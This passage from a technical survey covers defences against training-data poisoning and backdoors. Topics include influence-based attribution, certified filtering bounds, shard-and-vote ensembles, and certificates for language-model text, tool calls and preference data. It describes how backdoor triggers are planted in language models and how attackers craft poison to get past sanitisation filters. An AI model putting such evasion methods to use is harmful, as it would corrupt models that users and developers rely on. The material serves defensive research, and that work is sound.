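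Their own method found almost all of the poison. It scores similarity using both the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first word of the answer. On all three models, at least 99.9% of its top 100 records were poison. However, a trigger phrase probably gives prompts similar activations whether or not it does any harm, so the score might only be detecting the phrase.

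*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, addresses this possibility with a harder test. The group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on science questions so that a trigger caused a wrong answer in some contexts but not in others, which meant the training set also contained harmless examples with the trigger. Comparing activations alone gave an AUPRC of 0.492, but flagged 21% of those harmless examples, about twice as many as random selection did.

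TracIn did much better here than in the earlier experiment, but only with the right measure. It reached an AUPRC of 0.872 using the model's raw score for the answer letter. It reached 0.481 using the average loss over the whole response, which is closer to common practice, and did no better than chance using the loss on the explanation alone. Removing the 10% of records that the best version ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. So attribution can work on a model of this size, but a developer has to choose the measure before knowing what the attacker did.

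The attack in this test was also large. A random ranking scored 0.105, which suggests that about a tenth of the training set was poison. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples out of 100,000 to plant their fine-tuning backdoor, and finding so few is harder.

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight data-centre processors. Its method is faster because it computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers and leaves out the Hessian. The aim was to find ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, by comparing their gradients with those of unsafe responses. No attacker had planted anything in the dataset. Training without the 20% of examples that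 matched best reduced the success of a standard automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%, and mostly preserved the models' abilities. A developer facing a backdoor would want to discard far less than 20% of the data and stop far more of the attacks.

Reddy and colleagues also tested their scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 similar secure ones. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model, but only 60.4% on a Qwen model; guessing would give 50% on either. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the examples that cause the most misalignment also differ between models, so a list of harmful records compiled with one model may not work for another.

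Whether a gradient-based method works can depend on which layer's gradients it uses. The backdoor filter in *GradSentry* (2026) caught every poisoned example, with almost no false alarms, when it used gradients from the output layer, but it caught none when it used gradients from one of the matrices in the first layer.

### Why an estimate is not a guarantee

The influence-function formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in a record's weight. It also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. The loss of a deep network is not strictly convex, and training often stops before it reaches any minimum. Li and colleagues, summarising earlier research in their 2025 paper, describe influence functions for deep networks as fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger models.

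The approximation can fail even when its assumptions hold. Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simple linear classifier of clothing images, whose loss has a single lowest point, so that they could compare the estimates with exact answers. The more they changed a record's weight, the less the estimated ranking agreed with the true one. They also compared two exact rankings that measure slightly different effects, one based on taking one more gradient step on each record and the other on the inverse-Hessian formula, and found almost no correlation between them. For a large model there is usually no exact answer to compare with, so a developer can't easily tell which ranking to trust.

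Single-record scores can also miss poison that works as a group, because even an accurate leave-one-out score is close to zero for each of many near-identical records. Renormalisation helps by removing the penalty on records the model has learned well, but it is still a heuristic for finding groups and has no bound on what it misses.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also design the poison to evade it. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this by modifying the attack their method had handled worst, so that it also kept the poison's GAS scores low. The AUPRC fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poison, and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the target. However, the attacker could not compute the poison's exact effect on GAS and had to approximate it with four saved models. In one setting the defence removed only 17.5% of the poison, which corrected the target's label but left most of the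 attacker's records in the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that their defence will fail if an attacker can change the target's label with records that look no more influential than clean ones. They also suggest a cap on deletions that would trigger a human review, in case an attacker tries to make the filter delete good data.

These methods require an output that shows the behaviour. A developer who tested Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents only on standard requests would have no such output to trace, and a search for targets would find none unless one of the inputs contained the trigger.

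Even perfect attribution scores apply only to the dataset the developer has, and don't bound the damage from other datasets the attacker could have produced. Some certified methods bound this damage by enclosing all the weights that training on altered data could produce. An older approach bounds the damage from poisoned data that passes a filter.

### Filtering with a bound on the loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a developer who deletes outliers and then trains on what is left. The attacker starts from a clean set $D_c$ of $n$ records and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones, hoping to raise the model's average loss on new data. Let $F$ be the set of all possible records that the filter would let through. The worst average test loss is then at most approximately

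$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in D_c}\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)\;+\;\varepsilon\,\max_{z\in F}\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)\right]$$

For any weights $\theta$, each poisoned record that passes the filter has at most the largest loss found anywhere in $F$. The expression in brackets is therefore an upper bound on the total training loss divided by $n$. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so the loss it reaches cannot exceed this bound. Losses are never negative, so the clean records' share cannot exceed it either. The bound therefore holds for every $\theta$, and an algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that makes it lowest. The same search produces a candidate attack, and testing that attack shows how close a real attack can come to the bound.

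Two assumptions connect this calculation to the test loss. The dataset must be large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the loss on new data. The clean outliers that the filter deletes must also have little effect on the model, because the calculation treats all clean records as still present.

Steinhardt and colleagues began with an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class and deletes records too far from it. For telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, they certified an error of at most 7% even when the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data, and no attack they tried got above 4%. The IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack. Their attack raised the test error from 12% to 23% with poison equal to only 3% of the clean data (750 reviews added to 25,000), and the upper bound on the error was considerably higher. The reviews contain almost 90,000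 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to disguise poison.

A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. At 30% poison, the attacker could shift the estimated centres and raise the error on the digits to 40%, above the 7% bound for the idealised filter. With 5% poison or less, the digits were still certifiably safe.

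The bound requires a convex loss, which excludes deep networks. It covers only average loss, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact. Computing it also requires clean data, which a developer under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage.

A year later, the same three researchers published attacks on filters that a developer could run in practice (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*). The five filters flagged outliers by their distance from the class centre, distance along the line between the two centres, high loss, distance from their nearest neighbours, or poor fit to the main patterns in the data. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks got past these filters and raised the error of a linear classifier from 12% to 29% on IMDB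 and from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, all failed against the same defences.

The attacks work because these filters judge records one at a time, while an attacker can coordinate them. A record far from all the clean data passes a nearest-neighbour filter if the attacker places a few copies beside it. To get past a loss filter, Koh and colleagues first choose a set of bad weights, then look for poisoned records that have low loss under those weights and make training arrive at them. They assume a white-box attacker who also knows the test set. They also found that stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits the effect of any single record, can make the model easier to attack.

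## Training on separate shards and taking a vote

The toy spam filter was easy to certify because each training message had one vote. A neural network lacks this structure because every training record can shift every weight. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) recreates the structure by training many networks on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. Unlike data filtering, this method doesn't have to recognise poisoned records. A poisoned record may completely corrupt the network that trains on it, but it can change only that network's single vote.

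### From shards to a certificate

The developer first chooses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any record into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. The remainder after dividing this number by the number of shards $S$ determines the record's shard. The developer then trains one model separately on each shard. To classify a new input, every model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

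Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes records in $k$ of the shards. The other shards contain exactly the same records as before, so they produce the same models and the same votes. The proof makes no assumption about how the $k$ touched models behave, and lets the attacker choose their votes. The worst he can do is take $k$ votes from the winning label and give them all to the runner-up. If the winner had $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the winner stays ahead when

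$$V_1 - k > V_2 + k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

Every other label starts level with the runner-up or behind it, so the same condition covers them too.

Take 50 shards whose models cast 31 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for "frog". The lead is 19, which certifies $k=9$. After nine touched shards the worst count is 22 to 21, and a tenth makes it 21 to 22. A lead of exactly $2k$ leads to a tie, which Levine and Feizi break by a fixed order of the labels. Their exact formula for the certified radius takes this into account:

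$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{V_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(V_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $c$ is the winning label, $c'$ is any other label, and $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if $c'$ wins ties against $c$ and 0 otherwise. The half-brackets mean rounding down.

The certificate depends on how many shards the attacker alters, so 500 poisoned records in one shard do no more damage than a single record. An attacker who knows the hash function will therefore spread the poisoned records across different shards. The proof already covers this case, so the developer doesn't have to keep the hash function secret.

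### What one change can touch

Inserting a record changes only the shard that receives it, and deleting one changes only the shard it leaves. Altering a record amounts to deleting the old version and inserting the new one. If the alteration changes the hash, the record moves to another shard and both shards change. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts an alteration twice, so $i$ insertions, $d$ deletions and $m$ alterations touch at most $i+d+2m$ shards. The nine touched shards in the example cover nine insertions but only four arbitrary alterations. They also cover nine flipped labels, because the hash depends on the sum of an image's pixels and flipping the label doesn't change that sum.

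A record's shard must depend on that record alone. Suppose a developer instead assigned the records in order, with the first going to shard 1, the second to shard 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one record at the top of the list would push all the others into the next shard. All 50 models could then change, which would make the certificate invalid.

Training must also give the same model whenever a shard contains the same records. Levine and Feizi fix the random seed and sort each shard before training, so that the order in which records arrived has no effect. Even routine preprocessing can break the separation between shards. They started from training code that rescaled images using averages over the whole training set, which would have let one record slightly affect every model, so they computed the averages separately for each shard.

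Unlike the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, this method doesn't require the developer to have a clean dataset. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), which extends the voting to generated tokens, makes this point explicitly. If the 50 models in the example were trained on data that already contained nine inserted records, deleting those records would change at most nine shards, so training on the clean data would also have produced "cat".

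### The accuracy lost to small shards

A vote among $S$ models can never certify more than $S/2$ changes, so a large radius requires many shards. But adding shards leaves fewer records in each, which makes the models worse. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on the MNIST digits, the CIFAR10 photographs and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

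| Dataset | Shards | Records per shard (average) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
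| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough that a model trained on 20 examples is right half the time, and voting removes most of the remaining errors. Photographs are much harder. An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR10 classifies well over 90% of test images correctly, and splitting the data into even 50 shards lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But the predictions for half of the test images then withstand nine changes to the training set of 50,000. Dividing the traffic signs into 100 shards instead of 50 leaves about nine images per class in each shard, and both accuracy and robustness fall sharply.

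More shards can still help against larger attacks. With 50 shards, no CIFAR10 prediction can be certified against more than 25 changes to the training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later reported that with 250 shards, 13.6% of test images are classified correctly and provably withstand 50 changes. The developer therefore has to decide before training how large an attack to prepare for.

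The loss is much smaller if the attacker can only flip labels, because the images are then trustworthy and every model can learn from all of them. Levine and Feizi trained one shared network on the unlabelled images to extract useful features, then trained a simple classifier for each shard using only that shard's labels. On CIFAR10 with 1,000 shards, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and certified accuracy stayed at 50% or more for up to 392 flipped labels. To tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, they gave each shard a single label. The vote was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction withstood 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. However, an attacker who can alter images could corrupt the shared network and, through it, every vote.

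These results suggest that the accuracy loss depends on how many records a model needs to learn the task. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), also by Wang, Levine and Feizi, tests this by changing only the data augmentation, the altered copies of images added during training. Better augmentation doubled the certified robustness of Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR10 and tripled it on GTSRB without reducing accuracy. The conjecture in the title implies that if Deep Partition Aggregation used the most data-efficient way of training, no other defence could be better by more than a constant factor.

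Pretraining a language model this way would have far greater drawbacks. The largest corpus Souly and colleagues used has 260 billion tokens. Withstanding their gibberish backdoor would take 501 models, so each would get about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one they trained on the whole corpus.

The total compute needed for training hardly rises, since each record still goes to only one model. But every model has to run for every prediction, and Ghitu and Wicker name the resulting delay as the main open problem for language models.

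### Overlapping parts

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every shard the attacker touches had been voting for the winner, so that changing its vote reduces the lead by two. In the example, 12 of the 50 shards already vote for "dog", and an attacker who wants "dog" to win gains nothing by touching them. But he can choose which shards to touch, and enough of them vote for "cat" that he can ignore the rest.

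Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation method removes some of this choice. It divides the data into $S\times d$ small buckets and trains $S\times d$ models, each on $d$ buckets, so each model still sees about $1/S$ of the data. Each bucket goes to $d$ models, so a poisoned record can affect $d$ of the $S\times d$ votes, the same share as before. But these $d$ models usually disagree, and the attacker has to target them as a group.

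For a bucket $b$ and a rival label, let $a_b$ be the number of the bucket's models that vote for the winner, and $o_b$ the number that vote for neither the winner nor the rival. Corrupting the bucket reduces the winner's lead over that rival by at most

$$w_b = 2a_b + o_b$$

The prediction withstands $k$ insertions or deletions if, for every rival, the $k$ largest values of $w_b$ add up to less than the lead.

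With $d=32$, the example would have 1,600 models, and the lead would be 608 if their votes split in the same proportions as before. A bucket whose 32 models all vote for "cat" could reduce the lead by 64, so if every bucket were like this, the certificate would again be nine. If instead every bucket's models split in the same proportions as the whole, each bucket could reduce the lead by only about 44, and the certificate would be 13.

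Real buckets differ, and the attacker picks the most damaging ones, so the actual gain is smaller. On CIFAR10 with $S=50$ and $d=32$, Wang and colleagues increased the radius for 38% of the test images, by an average of 1.2 records. On MNIST with $S=1{,}200$, they increased it for 58% of the images, by an average of 18 records. Accuracy without poison was almost unchanged, but training took $d$ times as much computation.

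### Run-off votes

A plain vote also wastes the ballots for losing labels. Each model scores every label and votes for the one with the highest score, so the information in its other scores goes unused. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scored higher.

In the example, the seven models that chose "frog" now choose between "cat" and "dog". If five of them score "cat" higher, the count becomes 36 to 14, and the lead of 22 certifies the prediction against changes to ten shards instead of nine.

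The certificate also has to cover attacks on the first round. To keep "cat" out of the run-off, the attacker must push both "dog" and "frog" past it, which takes 15 shards. Replacing "dog" with "frog" in the run-off takes three, but "frog" must then beat "cat". If eight of the twelve "dog" models score "cat" above "frog", "cat" wins that run-off 39 to 11, and reversing the result takes at least 14 shards. The attack that needs the fewest shards is therefore making "dog" beat "cat" in the run-off, so the certificate remains ten.

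The second round requires no additional training. Rezaei and colleagues added it to Deep Partition Aggregation and raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR10 and 3.2 on GTSRB. The gains are largest against large attacks. When no training data is poisoned, accuracy falls slightly, because models that are wrong about an input now help decide its label. Against large attacks, adding a run-off can do better than Finite Aggregation with much less computation. With 250 shards on CIFAR10, training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d=16$.

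Developers can instead use the extra computation to train several copies of each shard's model from different random seeds and average their scores. Each shard still has one vote, but that vote depends less on the random seed. The next table compares the certified accuracy of all these methods, with $d=16$ for Finite Aggregation and 16 copies per shard for averaging.

| Dataset and value of $S$ | Insertions and deletions | Deep Partition Aggregation | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with run-off | Averaged copies with run-off |
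|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 78.9% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 400 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR10, 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 48.9% | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR10, 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 22.1% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR10, 250 | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 15 | 64.1% | 63.8% | 65.5% | 70.6% |

Most of these gains are a few points, but Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger one. With 32 copies per shard instead of 16, certified accuracy on CIFAR10 against 20 changes rose from 27.5% to 47.6%, almost 28 points above Finite Aggregation with $d=32$. The same doubling on GTSRB with 50 shards changed the results by less than half a point, so something other than the number of copies may explain much of the jump.

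On photographs, even the improved certificates are weak compared with real attacks. The clean-label attack that Hammoudeh and Lowd traced on CIFAR10 used 50 poisoned records. With that many inserted records, the best method in the table guarantees a correct answer on about a fifth of the test images.

The figures in the table date from 2022 and 2023, and the original 2020 results now serve mainly as a baseline. Rose and Oprea's 2026 overview of deterministic partitioning methods lists only one more recent method, published by Hammoudeh and Lowd in 2024.

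### One budget for a whole test set

The certified accuracies above are computed by certifying each test image separately. This is too pessimistic for attacks on overall accuracy, because the attacker must use the same poisoned data for every test image. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a test set of two images, where the attacker can change either prediction but not both. Separate certificates then guarantee 0% accuracy, although the worst case is 50%.

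Chen and colleagues compute a collective certificate, which covers the whole test set. They use a solver to find which shards an attacker should touch to change the most predictions, given every model's vote on every test example. On bank marketing records split into 20 shards, certifying each prediction separately gives an upper bound of 401 changed predictions out of 10,000 when the attacker touches one shard. The collective certificate lowers this bound to 282. When the attacker touches five shards, the bound falls only from 5,314 to 5,070, because there are so many combinations of five shards that one of them changes most of the vulnerable predictions together.

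The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the solver couldn't finish on the image datasets in the time allowed. Chen and colleagues therefore divided the test images into small groups, solved each group separately and added up the damage. The total is still a valid upper bound, because it lets the attacker choose different shards for each group, which a real attacker couldn't do. On CIFAR10, with the attacker altering ten of 50 shards, separate certificates for each image guaranteed 47.1% accuracy. The unfinished calculation on the whole test set raised this to 48.5%, and the grouped calculation raised it to 51.1%.

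A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions survive but not which ones. It is useful to a developer worried about sabotage of the whole model, but adds nothing for a user who needs to trust one particular answer.

### Certifying the models inside the vote

All these methods assume that a single poisoned record gives the attacker complete control of any model that trains on it. This assumption lets the proof work for any kind of model, but it is often far too pessimistic. If a developer could prove that each shard's model withstands a few changes to its data, the attacker would have to make more changes to flip each vote. In the 50-shard example, the attacker must flip ten votes to overturn the "cat" prediction. If flipping each vote required changing three labels, the attack would need 30 changed labels, and the certificate would rise from 9 to 29.

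*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) puts this idea into practice with EnsembleCert, a method that calculates how many flipped labels each shard's model can withstand and combines the results into a certificate for the vote. The calculation is exact for sufficiently wide neural networks and runs in polynomial time.

When the individual models were robust, a few large shards gave stronger guarantees than many small ones, so a developer no longer has to train every model on very little data to get a large radius. Experiments on single models also showed that dividing the data doesn't always achieve all the robustness a type of model is capable of. Some of the shards in earlier work may therefore have made robustness easier to prove without making the classifier much more robust. So far these results apply only to flipped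 labels and very wide networks, and the paper leaves practical certificates for networks of finite width to future work.

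## Certificates for generated text and tool calls

A language model writes by making one classification after another. At each step, it chooses the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and adds it to the text. If a developer trains one model per shard and has the models vote on the next token, the voting proof applies unchanged to that single token.

Certifying a whole answer is harder than certifying one token. The certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same, because the models vote on what follows those nine. If an attacker changes the second token, every model continues from a different text, and the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. Voting on complete answers would avoid this problem, but an answer of 100 tokens can take $50{,}000^{100}$ forms. Fifty models will rarely write the same 100 tokens, so nearly every answer would get a single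 vote and none would have a lead to certify.

### Stability and validity

In a classifier with a few labels, preventing any change and preventing one particular harmful change are almost the same task. In text they are very different, so Ghitu and Wicker define a separate guarantee for each. Let $F_D(x)$ be the ensemble's answer to prompt $x$ after training on $D$, and let $\mathcal{T}_k(D)$ be all the datasets that differ from $D$ by at most $k$ changes. Stability over the first $L$ tokens means that none of them changes:

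$$\forall D'\in\mathcal{T}_k(D):\quad F_{D'}(x)_{1:L} = F_D(x)_{1:L}$$

Validity means that the answer never falls into a specified harmful set $H$:

$$\forall D'\in\mathcal{T}_k(D):\quad F_{D'}(x)\notin H$$

Stability is the right property for a laboratory instruction such as "add 2.3 grams of the compound and heat it to 60 degrees", because changing either figure could ruin the experiment. It is too strict for advice on cleaning a kitchen counter. The answer can begin with "You should" or "To clean", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. In this case the developer wants validity, with the dangerous advice in $H$.

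Validity allows harmless rewording, so it can hold against larger attacks. However, somebody has to write down $H$, and nobody can list every way of giving the same bad advice. For example, a certificate against the phrase "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "add some ammonia to the bleach".

### Counting the votes a target needs

Targeted Partition Aggregation, Ghitu and Wicker's method, calculates how many shards an attacker must corrupt to make a chosen token win. Suppose 50 models are continuing "Clean the sink with bleach and", and "water" gets 31 votes, "soap" 12 and "ammonia" 7. These are the same counts as in the earlier example with 50 shards, so 10 corrupted shards are enough to put "soap" ahead. An attacker who wants "ammonia" must corrupt 13, because moving 12 votes from "water" to "ammonia" only produces a tie at 19.

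The attacker's best strategy is greedy. He always takes the next vote from whichever rival is ahead and gives it to the target. With one strong leader, as here, all the votes come from that leader. When two rivals are close, he has to take votes from both. Suppose the votes are 24, 20 and 6, and the target is the token with 6. He moves four votes from the leader, which leaves 20, 20 and 10, then takes from the two leaders in turn until the count is 16, 16 and 18. This takes 12 moves in all, whereas changing the output to the runner-up would have taken only three. The gap between stability and validity is widest in cases like this, where the models are split between harmless alternatives.

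The same result follows from a short calculation. After $k$ moves the target has $V_t+k$ votes, so every rival must end with at most $V_t+k-1$. The attack needs the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{c\neq t}\max\big(0,\ V_c-(V_t+k-1)\big)\ \le\ k$$

The left side is the number of votes the attacker must take from the rivals, and the right side is the number it can take. For "ammonia", $k=12$ requires the attacker to take $31-18=13$ votes, which is more than it can take. With $k=13$ the requirement falls to 12, so the attack succeeds.

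The formula printed in the paper needs correcting before anyone uses it. For this example it reduces to

$$7+\left\lfloor\frac{31-7+1}{2}\right\rfloor = 19$$

and the accompanying theorem states that no attack with fewer than 19 changes can succeed, although 13 are enough. The 19 is the number of votes at which the target draws level with the leader, and the number of votes moved is that figure minus the seven the target already had. This gives 12, so 11 changes are safe however the ensemble breaks ties. The indexing is also inconsistent. The algorithm numbers the vote counts from zero, but its last line makes sense only if they start from one, and reading it from zero gives 10. These are probably slips in writing, because the paper's formula for several prompts treats the same expression as a vote count and does subtract the target's own votes. They make no difference for a target that starts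 with no votes, provided the counts are numbered from one.

### From one token to a conversation

To certify the beginning of an answer, the ensemble votes on the first token, adds the winner to the text, votes on the second, and so on. Suppose the first three tokens withstand 9, 15 and 3 changes to the training data. An attacker with three changes cannot alter the first token, so the models still vote on the second from the same text. The attacker cannot alter the second or third token either, so all three withstand three changes, the smallest of the three numbers.

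For validity, the developer gives the models the harmful phrase one token at a time and calculates at each point how many changes to the training data would make the next harmful token win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest number. This is safe but lower than necessary if the aim is to block the complete phrase, because the attacker must win every vote with the same poisoned dataset. If the four words of a phrase need 13, 4, 3 and 11 changes, the smallest number is 3, but the attacker needs at least 13 changes to produce all four words. The smallest number is appropriate if the attacker might have another way to start the phrase, for example by putting its opening words in the prompt.

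Voting on every token is slow because no model can start on the next token until all of them have voted. Phrase-level certificates reduce the waiting by letting each model write several tokens alone and then counting votes for whole phrases. The voting proof is the same, with phrases in place of labels. However, models that give the same advice in slightly different words now vote for different phrases, so the winning phrase has a smaller lead when phrases are longer. Ghitu and Wicker tried phrases of five tokens and obtained guarantees similar to those for single tokens, while validity needed about a fifth as many rounds of voting. Later phrases were often more robust than early ones, partly because the models tended to give stock refusals, which are hard for an attacker to change but don't help someone who asked a reasonable question.

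Attacking a conversation is harder than attacking a single reply, because the poisoned ensemble has to repeat its dangerous advice if the user asks "Are you sure?" The attacker must use the same corrupted shards for every reply, so Ghitu and Wicker adapt the collective certificate of Chen and colleagues to batches of prompts.

### A test on tool calls

Validity is easiest to specify for an agent that chooses from a fixed list of tools, since every possible wrong choice is on the list. Ghitu and Wicker kept the 150 most common tools in Toucan, a public collection of agent transcripts, which left 50,000 training examples. They divided these into 500 shards of 100 examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They counted a call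 to any tool other than the ensemble's own choice as harmful.

In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 records, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. A vote among 500 models can certify at most about 250 changes, so the models must have been almost unanimous. If each record's content determines its shard, the certificate covers 248 insertions or deletions, but only 124 arbitrary alterations. Even 124 is more than the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, though they attacked a different model and behaviour.

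The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Without a comparison to one model trained on all 50,000 examples, these figures don't show how much sharding reduced accuracy. Scoring the choice of tool also doesn't test whether the agent passes it the right inputs, and the correct tool called with a malicious file path may do as much harm as the wrong tool.

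The main practical obstacle is the computation needed for each answer. Training all 500 models took under two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel could reduce the delay to about 0.3 seconds, but would still require 500 times the computation of one model.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried training only the last three layers of each model. The other 13 layers are identical in all 500 copies, so the copies can share that part of the computation. This produced answers up to 5.9 times faster, in roughly 25 seconds, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes an attack needs fell to 163. A company that answers millions of requests a day would find either version expensive, so for now the method is better suited to rare decisions with serious consequences.

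### Tests on preference data

Developers also train chat models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public set of such pairs from Anthropic into 20 shards and trained three small open models on each shard. The certificates cover only changes to these preference pairs.

In the table, a stable token is one that no permitted change to the data can alter. The stable-token column gives the average length of the certified beginning of an answer. The run-off columns use the second round of voting described earlier. For validity, the target was the less safe answer in each pair, and the last column gives the average number of tokens before an attacker could induce the harmful text.

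| Model | Changed records | First token stable, plain vote | First token stable, run-off | Stable tokens, run-off | Harmful first token blocked | Tokens before harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6% | 100.0% | 8.1 | 100.0% | 20.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 3.7 | 99.1% | 19.3 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 0.8 | 54.8% | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3% | 100.0% | 8.3 | 100.0% | 20.5 |
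| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2% | 90.6% | 3.2 | 98.5% | 18.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 0.8 | 26.2% | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8% | 100.0% | 8.0 | 100.0% | 25.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 4.5 | 95.6% | 21.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 1.3 | 38.6% | 8.6 |

Even with a single changed record, the stable part of an answer averages only about eight tokens, roughly half a sentence. With nine changes, it is hardly more than a word. Validity lasts much longer, but each case tested only one particular harmful answer, and many others would also serve an attacker.

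The collective certificate appears to improve validity greatly. Against nine changes, with prompts in batches of 100, the guaranteed share of blocked first tokens rose from between 26% and 55% to between 93% and 99%. The corresponding certificate for stability never gained more than about nine percentage points. The validity figures may be too high, because the printed formula assumes the attacker cannot influence any shard that does not yet vote for the target, while the proof assumes this of the shards that already do. If the code followed the printed formula, it would have assumed an attacker with almost no influence, and the guarantee would be much too strong.

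Ghitu and Wicker also ran an attack far larger than any certificate from 20 shards could cover. They poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs so that ending a prompt with "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured success as the increase in how often the subject appeared, compared with a model trained on clean data. The attack was less successful against the ensemble than against a single model in all 24 comparisons. In the worst case for the single model, success was 48.9% against the single model and 5.7% against the ensemble, the highest figure for any ensemble.

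Voting may not fully explain this result. With poison in a tenth of the data, practically every shard would have contained some, so there was no majority of clean models to outvote the rest. To keep the total amount of training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for only 250, so the shard models may have learned the backdoor less well because they trained for less time. Testing one model after 250 steps on the full dataset would help to separate the two effects.

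### Triggers in the prompt

The certificate compares two ensembles on the same prompt and doesn't separately account for an attacker's ability to alter that prompt. A certificate computed for a prompt that contains the trigger is still valid for that exact prompt. But high certified figures on ordinary test prompts don't show that the vote lead will be large on prompts with a trigger, because an attacker chooses the trigger to change the votes. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems their method leaves open.

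An earlier method, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), covers both halves of such an attack, but only for classifiers. It divides words into groups instead of dividing records into shards. A hash function assigns each word to a group, and each model trains on every text, but only on the words in its own group. At test time, the method splits the new text in the same way. If the trigger is the nonsense word "cf", it belongs to the same group in every text, so only one model ever receives it, whether the attacker put it into ten training texts or half of them.

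With seven groups and a unanimous vote, no trigger of up to three words can change the prediction. Sorting the words within each group into a fixed order also prevents the attacker from using sentence structure as a trigger. Pei and colleagues report that, on a set of film-review sentences, one backdoor attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against every uncertified defence they tested.

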